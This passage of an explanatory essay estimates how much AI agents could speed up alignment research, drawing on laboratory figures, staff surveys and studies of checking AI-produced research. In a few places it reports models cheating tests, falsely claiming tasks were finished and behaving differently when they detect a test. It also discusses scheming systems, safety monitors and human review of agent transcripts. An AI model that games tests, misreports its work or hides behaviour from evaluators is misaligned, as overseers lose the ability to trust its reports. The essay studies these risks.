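Suppose that a theorist spends four weeks finding the right formal statement about debate and eight weeks proving it. If an agent could prove it in a day, the project would take 29 days instead of 84, a 2.9-fold speed-up. Even faster proving could then save at most one more day. A fast humanlike researcher would also shorten the first four weeks, because finding the statement takes thought, just as proving it does. At s = 30, with no waiting, the whole project would take 2.8 days.

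## What laboratories and working researchers report about speed

Researchers who use AI agents every day can report how much faster their own projects go, which the experiments on agents did not measure. Dan Braun has published a detailed account from his alignment research on parameter decomposition, an interpretability method that tries to split a neural network's weights into simple parts that each do one job. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, he estimated that better tools could make his team's work three to five times faster than a year earlier, even if AI models stopped improving. Two months later he cut the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times.

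### Why Braun halved his estimate

Braun's team had spent most of its time going round a loop:

1. Train small "toy" models many times with different settings, which researchers call a hyperparameter sweep.
2. Study the metrics and charts, and work out what might be going wrong.
3. Run more sweeps, or change the training method, for example by designing a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce).
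4. Start again.

One enormous sweep at the start would not replace the loop. Braun's team was comparing more than 20 loss functions and other changes to training, and 20 variants with three settings of five values each make 2,500 combinations. Braun usually wanted to cover the whole grid because he needed to learn how the settings affect one another as well as which ones work. Without hundreds of chips this takes a long time, and people then struggle to interpret the results.

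Braun planned to have many agents each repeat the loop a few times, since he expected them to get off track if they went on longer. People would review a shortlist of results and ideas, then point the agents in new directions. He expected most of the gain to come from repeated sweeps, because the analysis between them often relied on clear metrics and needed little thought. He considered designing better training methods too hard for the models of the time, but thought a list of their suggestions might still give an expert an idea.

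The team then moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics became less clear. The team had to think hard about which variants were worth trying, whereas before it had tested many small ones. Braun decided that he had generalised too far from the previous 6 to 12 months of work, although he still believed he had once underestimated how much AI could speed up safety research.

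Longer runs would delay any researcher, but harder decisions would mainly delay agents that can't make them. The table below illustrates the difference with invented hours, chosen so that the agents' speed-ups fall within Braun's two ranges. In this example, the agents read the results instantly, while people still decide what to try next.

| Models | Sweep | Reading results | Deciding what to try | Whole round | Speed-up with agents | Speed-up with a fast researcher (s = 30) |
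|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 1 hour | 6 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 | 6.5 |
| Real | 3 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1.7 | 3.1 |

The fast humanlike researcher also loses about half of the gain, because the three-hour sweep takes up nearly all of what remains of the round. But its speed-up on real models is still almost twice that of the agents, because it can also make the decisions.

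Braun published both estimates by January 2026, so they describe older agents than those in Anthropic's two experiments. Newer agents may be better at choosing variants but would still have to wait three hours for a sweep.

### Researchers who report smaller gains

One researcher who replied to Braun agreed that people waste a ridiculous amount of time on menial work but doubted that agents could easily take it over. They had already arranged their experiments to give quick feedback, and expected further gains from personally building better infrastructure and search methods. They also thought a cleverer search could in principle replace the grid and still show how settings interact.

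If that is right, ordinary engineering could provide some of the gain that Braun expected from agents, and well-organised researchers would gain less. At s = 30, a fast humanlike researcher could do two working weeks of this engineering in under three hours.

METR's staff, whose work is close to alignment research, are also cautious. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including its own employees, about the effects of AI tools. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

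METR's staff may be better calibrated than other people because they know about an earlier METR trial, in which open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They may instead have corrected too far, and their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The gap between speed and value arises partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. At METR, for example, people have generated a diagram of how all of a project's tasks depend on one another, built a web page for following long agent runs, and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check (Kwa, 2026). Someone might do such a task 20 times faster than by hand and still gain little, because the task wasn't worth doing by hand.

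METR looked closely at seven survey respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey is also a poor guide to the average researcher, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The distinction between speed and value still matters for any estimate of a speed-up in alignment research, because a team can produce extra work, such as new dashboards, without finishing its original project any sooner.

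### What Anthropic's numbers measure

Anthropic has published more figures than any other laboratory discussed here, several of them in its *When AI builds itself* (2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's newer R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does. The figures measure different things, and only the last row of the table concerns the overall pace of progress.

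| Figure | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | The share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
| 8 times | April to June 2026 | Lines of code that a typical engineer merges per day, compared with 2024 |
| 52 times | April 2026 | How much faster a small training program ran after Claude rewrote it |
| 4 times | March 2026 | The median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Claude, compared with no AI |
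| 26% | August 2026 | The share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| Well short of 2 times | April 2026 | The increase in the overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress due to AI |

Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. A high share doesn't establish how much time engineers save, because they must still direct and review the work. Anthropic also warns that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

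The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

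The 52× figure measures how much faster the program runs, not how much faster the researcher works. Nobody has reported how long a person would need to match it. The figure also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic says not to read it as a speedup of real training.

Still, faster programs would shorten a part of research that faster thinking cannot. The hypothetical interpretability project includes 14 days of waiting for training runs. If better code halved that wait, a fast researcher would finish in about 25 days instead of 32, and the speed-up would rise from 3.1 to 4. Small alignment experiments may have plenty of room for such improvements, because researchers rarely have reason to optimise code they will use only a few times.

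The 26% figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. The ratings describe who does the work but don't measure how soon it finishes. If Claude completes a task in an hour and its supervisor looks at the result two days later, the task counts as led by Claude but may not have finished any sooner.

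Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on records of its researchers' sessions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that Claude can catch some mistakes but seldom improves on a good decision. A good researcher who thought 30 times faster would presumably also avoid many of the wrong turns by considering each step for longer.

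### Staff polls

Self-reported gains at Anthropic have grown quickly. In a post by the forum user wunan, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk noted in November 2025 that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 had reported a median gain of 2x, though he suspected the numbers were inflated. The median in the March 2026 poll was 4x. By October, some employees reported in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12x faster.

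Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below 4 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR was also concerned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

The polls and most of the other figures mix alignment researchers with everyone else, or concern capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and propose that companies track this directly.

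According to the index release, safety work received about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, but about 12% of the AI-driven part. Safety teams may therefore rely more heavily on agents than the rest of the company. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. This evidence fits the argument that labour matters more in alignment, but the data cover one week at one company.

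### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

The "well short of" twofold figure comes from Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in another system card that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

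It is tempting to work backwards from these numbers to the share of research that used to be coding. By the speed-up formula, if coding became instant, nothing else changed, and the whole went less than twice as fast, coding must have taken under half of the time. This inference depends on several assumptions:

- *Coding takes almost no time.* If it were only eight times faster, coding could have taken up to 57% of the time without the whole going twice as fast.
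- *The overall pace depends only on researchers' time.* It also depends on chips. Coding could have filled most of a researcher's day, and the company's progress could still have less than doubled because its experiments had to wait for compute.
- *People do the same work as before.* Anthropic's own figures contradict this. If each project still needed the same amount of code, code output could not have risen eightfold while progress less than doubled. Some of the extra code must be longer than it needs to be, or serve work that people would have skipped.
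- *Anthropic measured its progress correctly.* It has not published its method.

Kwa's calculation relaxes the first three. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and he uses an economic formula in which extra code helps, but less and less:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when he varies how easily code can replace other work. If researchers could do little with extra code, they would have moved their time elsewhere, and code output would not have risen so much.

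AI may also write more lines than people do for the same task. METR's early trial suggests, with wide uncertainty, that developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, and helps less with critical code than with routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1, though his central estimate is about 2.5.

Kwa estimates the effect on the whole company with a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive would multiply the overall pace by 1.77, and doubling the pace would take researchers who are about 3.5 times as productive. Anthropic's low figure and its staff's high ones could therefore both be roughly right. Kwa says that others at METR disagree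 with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

Fast humanlike researchers would speed up all of the thinking, not just the coding. By the same rule, at s = 30 and with the same compute, research would go about 6.5 times as fast. This estimate uses an exponent meant for much smaller changes. The gain would probably be larger for alignment teams that use few chips per researcher.

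The best outside check on these figures is METR's November 2026 estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the estimate as 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for other uncertainties. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would make the gain from AI alone about 1.7 times. That is close to Kwa's 1.77, but the two estimates cover different periods and the match may be a coincidence.

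METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's own collection of benchmarks, which consist of easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

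### More code in software projects

Software projects outside the laboratories show a similar gap between writing code and finishing something. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages describe the same developers, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

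*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares software projects before and after they adopted coding agents. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, monthly commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. There was no clear change in either for projects that already used an AI-assisted code editor. Code became more complex in both groups, by 35% and 43%, which makes it harder for people to understand and modify.

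Alignment research differs from software product development in ways that could make agents more or less useful. Researchers throw away much of their experimental code, so it matters less if the code is hard to maintain. But a faulty experiment can produce a believable wrong result, whereas bugs in a product often cause crashes or complaints from users. The equivalent of a product release in alignment research is a finding that other researchers can rely on, and no study has yet measured whether agents increase the number of such findings.

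### Agents that wait for people

OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own research shows how much work the company gives to agents, but doesn't estimate the overall acceleration. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips had grown too. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

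OpenAI researchers whose experiments broke used to wait for help from the teams that run the company's infrastructure. Agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Faster thinking alone would not remove such delays, but if they are common in alignment research too, agents could shorten some of the waiting that the speed-up formula treats as fixed.

Agents also wait for researchers, who had to step in during more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October 2026 study of work at Anthropic, which found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions that people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At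 Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an Anthropic engineer who describes facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

If an agent works for two hours of a ten-hour session and waits for a person for the other eight, an infinitely fast agent would cut the session to eight hours, a speed-up of 1.25. A person who answered every question instantly would cut it to two hours, a speed-up of 5. This comparison overstates how much waiting matters, because many of those hours may fall at night or while the person is directing other agents, and an idle agent costs little. But it suggests that making agents faster will speed up the work only slightly until someone can direct them faster.

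A fast humanlike researcher could take over that role, since at s = 30 it would need two minutes to think through a question that takes a person an hour.

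## Whether faster output can be checked and used

When a fast humanlike AI researcher finishes a piece of work, someone still has to decide whether it is right and whether to act on it. In alignment, the most important decision is whether a new AI system is safe enough to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AIs doing alignment research could lead a developer to misjudge whether a system is safe enough, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

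### How honest work could produce a false verdict

Bowkis and colleagues call the final product of automated alignment research an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next AI system is to be scheming. It might be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. If researchers know they have failed to align the system, the developer can hold it back. A convincing but wrong assessment is worse, because the developer would deploy a dangerous system believing it was safe. A misaligned AI researcher could cause this deliberately, but the argument does not depend on sabotage.

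Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, because they cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm. They therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or weaker models they have deliberately made misaligned. Someone must then judge how much these results reveal about the real system.

People can make some fuzzy judgements reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say how they know. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed without good evidence in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing their ideas, but a mistake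 in an overconfident safety assessment may only come to light when the AI is deployed.

Combining the evidence can also go wrong, even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. An example with invented numbers shows how much that shared assumption matters. A developer initially thinks the system is 50% likely to be scheming. Each paper reports one test, which an honest system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

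If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a schemer would then pass every test, the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 9%. It would still be about 9% after 10,000 more papers based on the same theory. Fast researchers could write those papers quickly, but the developer would learn almost nothing from them.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers rely on the same interpretability technique. Others go unnoticed until they fail. For instance, if a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

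### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find:

- *Optimisation pressure.* Developers train AI systems to win human approval. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- *Alien mistakes.* AI systems may make errors that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test.
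- *Correlated research.* AI agents share weights, training methods and data, so they tend to be wrong together.
- *Research volume.* A larger body of evidence has more hidden connections, and reviewers who have to read quickly catch less.
- *Arguments that people can't evaluate.* A method for aligning a superintelligent system might depend on concepts that humans can't follow.

Today's models make many errors that people can still catch. On impossible coding tasks, which tempt models to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, the researchers confirmed cheating in only 2.4% of attempts.

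In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic avoided part of the problem of checking output by using benchmarks to catch bad research. The paper acknowledges that its results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, and that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. A person still has to judge how good those proxies are.

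### Which reasons would apply to a fast humanlike researcher

A fast humanlike researcher would mostly make the mistakes human researchers make, such as using too small a sample or trusting a favourite hypothesis too much. Experienced reviewers know how to look for these.

Humans could also understand its arguments, because one good researcher can learn what another has worked out, but this would take time. A researcher who worked alone for a calendar year at Finnveden's rate would have 15 years of ideas to explain, and a colleague might need months to catch up.

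The optimisation pressure to please reviewers would depend on how developers made the researcher. An emulated person would have only the usual human wish to impress colleagues. A system that learned to imitate a scientist and was then trained further on reviewers' ratings would be under more pressure. Keeping only the copies whose reports reviewers liked would have a similar effect.

Correlated errors and the volume of output to check would remain problems. Copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge which experiments are worth running, found that a team of agents proposed, on average, no measurably better experiments than a single agent running on the same model. This suggests that copies may add little. Developers could reduce the problem by copying fifty researchers with different backgrounds. That would make the workforce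 about as correlated as a human field, though a whole field can still share an error, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. The volume of output would grow with every increase in speed.

Humanlike researchers' work would also be easier to trust. Carlsmith points out that people judge research partly by the process that produced it. When a colleague presents a result, you usually have good reason to think they were trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI system, so its work needs closer inspection. An emulation of a well-known scientist would keep much of the scientist's reputation, at least until it had lived through many more years than the original.

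### Using experiments to improve the checking

Carlsmith agrees that people are poor judges of conceptual research, and notes that alignment researchers disagree even about which existing alignment work is any good. Because he trusts people's judgement of experiments far more, he proposes to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. If AI could do experimental work as well as the top human experts, it could run large numbers of tests like these:

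- *Known answers.* Researchers see which forms of debate lead an uninformed judge to an answer that they already know is true.
- *Held-out results.* Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reach the same results with the model's help.
- *Planted mistakes.* Researchers write philosophical arguments with subtle flaws, find people who miss the flaws, and test whether AI assistance helps them.
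- *Forecasts.* A model trained only on data up to a certain date predicts what happened next.

Automated researchers could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't, and look inside the model for signs of whether to trust it. Carlsmith expects companies to do some of this for their own reasons, since capabilities research and medicine also involve results that are hard to evaluate. He worries that their solutions might arrive too late for alignment.

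He acknowledges that the tests are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because those fields have few known answers and less agreement about what good work looks like. He suggests starting with narrow questions on which analytic philosophers agree, such as whether an objection is forceful. He also accepts that the experiments might show that even the best AI-assisted checking helps only a little. A large group of untrained people, for example, probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided. He thinks checking research at the level of top human experts should be much easier than checking superhuman research, which is a reason to prefer humanlike AI researchers.

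How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs, and when. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that matches the best alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence would require such advances. On this view, the people checking the work have some time to get better at it before the hardest material arrives.

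Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checking will improve so easily. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests can judge honesty no better than those tests do. Dividing a difficult judgement into parts still leaves some difficult parts, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the real model. Existing methods such as debate also lack a good way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are linked. Bowkis and colleagues still recommend several of the same experiments as Carlsmith, including tests with planted errors and tests on completed research that a model has never seen.

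One reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a problem that these experiments may not solve. If an AI reviewer names a gap in a paper, people can usually confirm that the gap is there, but they can't confirm a report that nothing is missing.

### How well AI can judge arguments now

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about AI reviewers of conceptual work. The largest part of the index has 560 short texts that take a position, often in philosophy or on risks from AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings match theirs. The rest tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent with one another and how well it reasons about decisions involving copies of itself.

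In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. The estimated ceiling is about 91 because human ratings are too noisy to match perfectly. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on rating arguments by about August 2027.

A model that scored at the ceiling would judge arguments much as a good researcher does, as a humanlike reviewer must. But Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score would not reveal mistakes the model shares with Cooper. Checking the ratings was also slow. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people each gave a rating and then spent seven or eight hours in total discussing them.

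AI reviewers have been less reliable with whole papers. Human experts outright rejected papers that Kirgis and colleagues had agents write, but the agents' own AI reviewers had mostly recommended only a weak rejection. Harsher reviews might have led the agents to change direction instead of making small revisions.

### When output rises twelvefold

An invented example shows what happens if writing speeds up and checking doesn't. A team produces five reports a month, and one in five contains a serious error. A careful check takes a person four days and catches three out of four errors. One full-time reviewer, working 20 days a month, can check every report and misses about one error every four months.

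Fast researchers then raise output twelvefold, to 60 reports a month with 12 serious errors. The same reviewer still checks five reports, about 8% of the total, and finds fewer than one error a month on average, so about 11 go undetected. If the developer relies only on checked reports, it still has just five a month to use, despite the increase in output.

The reviewers could also be fast humanlike researchers. At s = 30, one of them could do the required 240 days of checking in eight days. Reading would no longer be the limit, and the result would depend on who the reviewers were. The table assumes that two-thirds of the errors come from beliefs shared by all copies of the author, and that a copy can't see these errors. It also assumes that reviewers otherwise catch three out of four errors, as a person does.

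| Reviewers | Reports checked a month | Serious errors that remain, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | about 11 |
| Copies of the author | 60 | 9 |
| Fast researchers with other backgrounds | 60 | 3 |

Adding more copies of the author would eventually catch the last careless slip, but the eight errors from shared beliefs would remain.

The human reviewer could, for example, use those 20 days to check a random sample of the reports and estimate the error rate of the whole. If five randomly chosen reports are all sound, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%. After a year, if 60 reports have all been sound, it is unlikely to be above 5%. But the reviewer would still miss the errors that Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with, which are those that human reviewers can't recognise.

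The other option is to check what the reports have in common. If all 60 rested on ten main assumptions, the reviewer could spend two days on each assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which one agent periodically condenses a large body of research into a few new papers. A second agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone, and its success shows how much the condensed version has kept. People would have far less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about, but they would still have to trust that the condensed version hadn't left out an important assumption.

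Formal proofs are still an exception, because a computer can check them without anyone reading everything the agents wrote. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof wrote 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read.

### Institutions as the limit

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about the quality of judgement, while *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is about organisations. The second paper disputes what it calls the "big" claim, that the productivity of alignment research depends on how capable AI systems are and so will rise along with the danger from more advanced systems. It argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment more than a lack of intelligence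 does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

If that is right, fast humanlike researchers would help less than calculations based on thinking speed suggest. They would still help, because much of institutions' work is thinking, such as reading reports, writing procedures and planning reviews. Faster thinking would do less to speed up hiring, getting several departments to agree, or settling who is responsible for a decision.

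People can review only a small part of the work AI agents do, judging by AI companies' monitoring of their own agents. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewing 5,000 flags from a single incident would take 100 weeks, although a company could presumably move faster in an emergency. These figures cover safety review, in which staff look for harmful behaviour, and not the checking of research results.

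In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after the person began looking. A researcher at s = 30 could do 75 hours of thinking in those two and a half hours.

People also still make the larger decisions. *rTaste* cites an assessment by METR that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or making budget decisions at any of four leading AI companies. Africa thinks funders in the field should stop paying for more capacity to run projects, because senior researchers with good judgement become more valuable as carrying out research gets cheaper. These researchers would also be the natural reviewers of AI research, which would further increase the demand for their time.

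### What would count as evidence

The most direct test of human review is to plant errors and count how many get through. Airport security in the United States already does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same by hiding flaws throughout their agents' work. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such a test would probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

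Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test for research in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Their worry would gain support if conceptual errors survived much more often than experimental ones, or if copies of the author kept missing the same errors. Carlsmith's optimism would gain support if people with AI help found planted flaws in philosophy about as well as in physics. Success in physics alone would be weaker evidence. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay on how to tell whether automated alignment will fail, warns that early successes may leave little margin for error if things then go wrong suddenly.

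Laboratories could test the claim about institutions with records they may already have, showing when research results were finished, checked and first used. If the writing gets faster with each new model but the waits for checking and first use stay the same or grow, the organisation is the limit. If those waits also shrink without any new staff or procedures, a lack of intelligence was holding the work back.

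## Whether alignment work could keep pace with capabilities

Even if people learned to check AI research well, and fast humanlike researchers produced trustworthy alignment results many times faster than people do now, the results would come too late if someone built a dangerous system first. The same researchers could help build that system. According to Transformer, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. Greenblatt says the companies fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust."

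### The ratio of the two speed-ups

Let a be the speed-up of alignment work and c the speed-up of capabilities research. Suppose that a dangerous system is T years away at today's pace, and that the alignment work it requires would take W years at today's pace. With the new researchers, the system arrives after T/c years and the alignment work takes W/a years. The work is finished in time if:

a/c ≥ W/T

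Making the AI researchers faster speeds up both alignment and capabilities work, so it doesn't necessarily raise the ratio of the alignment speedup to the capabilities speedup. If alignment work went 12 times faster and capabilities work went 20 times faster, people would have finished less alignment work by the time a dangerous system arrived than if nobody had built the AI researchers.

The table applies this to the three invented projects, whose speed-ups at s = 30 were about 12, 3.1 and 1.4. It assumes the dangerous system is three years away at today's pace. The last three columns show how much alignment work would be finished by the time it arrives, measured in years at today's pace.

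| Capabilities research | Time until the system arrives | Theory | Studies on small models | Studies that train large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace, no AI researchers | 36 months | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 2 times faster | 18 months | 18 years | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 3 times faster | 12 months | 12 years | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 months | 3.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |

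If AI researchers compress three years of capabilities progress into one, alignment theory speeds up much more than capabilities, small-model studies speed up about as much, and large-model studies speed up less. If capabilities progress doubled in speed, small-model studies would also speed up more than capabilities. If it sped up tenfold, even theory would speed up only slightly more.

Extra theory may not make up for missing experiments. Suppose a safe system requires six years of theory, three years of small-model studies and two years of large-model studies, all done in parallel. If capabilities progressed three times faster, the theory would take six months, the small-model studies just under 12 months and the large-model studies 17 months. The dangerous system would arrive after 12 months, five months before the large-model studies were finished, and faster thinking would barely help.

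Alignment could also fall behind if the new researchers could do capabilities work before they could do alignment work. If the gap were six months, capabilities would advance by a year and a half in that time and alignment by only half a year. By the time the system arrived, researchers would have completed about two years' worth of small-model studies instead of three.

### Would capabilities gain more?

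In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation would speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. His main reason is that capabilities researchers have clear measures of success, such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix. The best public score was around 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several systems had passed 85% by early 2026. An automated researcher can work directly towards a score like this, and a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Alignment researchers want systems that don't deceive people or seek power, but these properties are hard to define and score.

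Capabilities metrics have flaws too. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. But developers can notice such flaws when people use the product. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research similarly argued that capabilities researchers can ultimately check their progress against revenue, while alignment researchers have only fallible human judgement. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again.

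An alignment test can mislead researchers, however fast they work, if the model detects that it is a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, found signs in 29% that it had detected the test. When researchers suppressed that internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more.

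Lermen also argues that clean scores make it easier to train agents for capabilities research, but this advantage would not matter for a fast humanlike researcher. He accepts that parts of alignment have benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues' agents made quick progress on ten failures that had benchmarks.

In an earlier post, *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, Lermen compared alignment to digging at a site where nobody knows what lies underground. If it is all sand, enough workers with shovels will finish the job. If there is bedrock under the sand, no amount of human-level labour will get through, and speeding up alignment work doesn't matter. He thinks sand over bedrock is more likely. One commenter expected checking to limit the speed-up, probably to no more than three times, because people need a lot of skilled labour to tell good research from research that only looks good.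 If that is right and capabilities go three times faster, theory would only keep pace instead of gaining fourfold.

Greenblatt is more hopeful. In a reply to Michael Dickens's post *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, he pointed out that AI researchers who accelerate capabilities could also accelerate alignment. Alignment research might even speed up more, because a shortage of compute could slow it less than capabilities research. He also thought that alignment might have a solution that keeps working as systems improve, whereas capabilities researchers would have to keep finding better algorithms. If so, W is a fixed amount of work that researchers have to do only once.

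In the speed-up formula, this disagreement is about how much of capabilities research is thinking. At s = 30, capabilities research goes three times as fast if it is 69% thinking, and ten times as fast if it is 93% thinking. If its share were 30%, as in the hypothetical large-model study, it would go only 1.4 times as fast. Alignment theory would then speed up almost nine times as much as capabilities research, small-model studies about twice as much, and large-model studies by the same amount. The Forethought interviewees' estimates for past capabilities projects implied shares from 34% to 93%, which is consistent with either side.

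### Would companies use the researchers for alignment?

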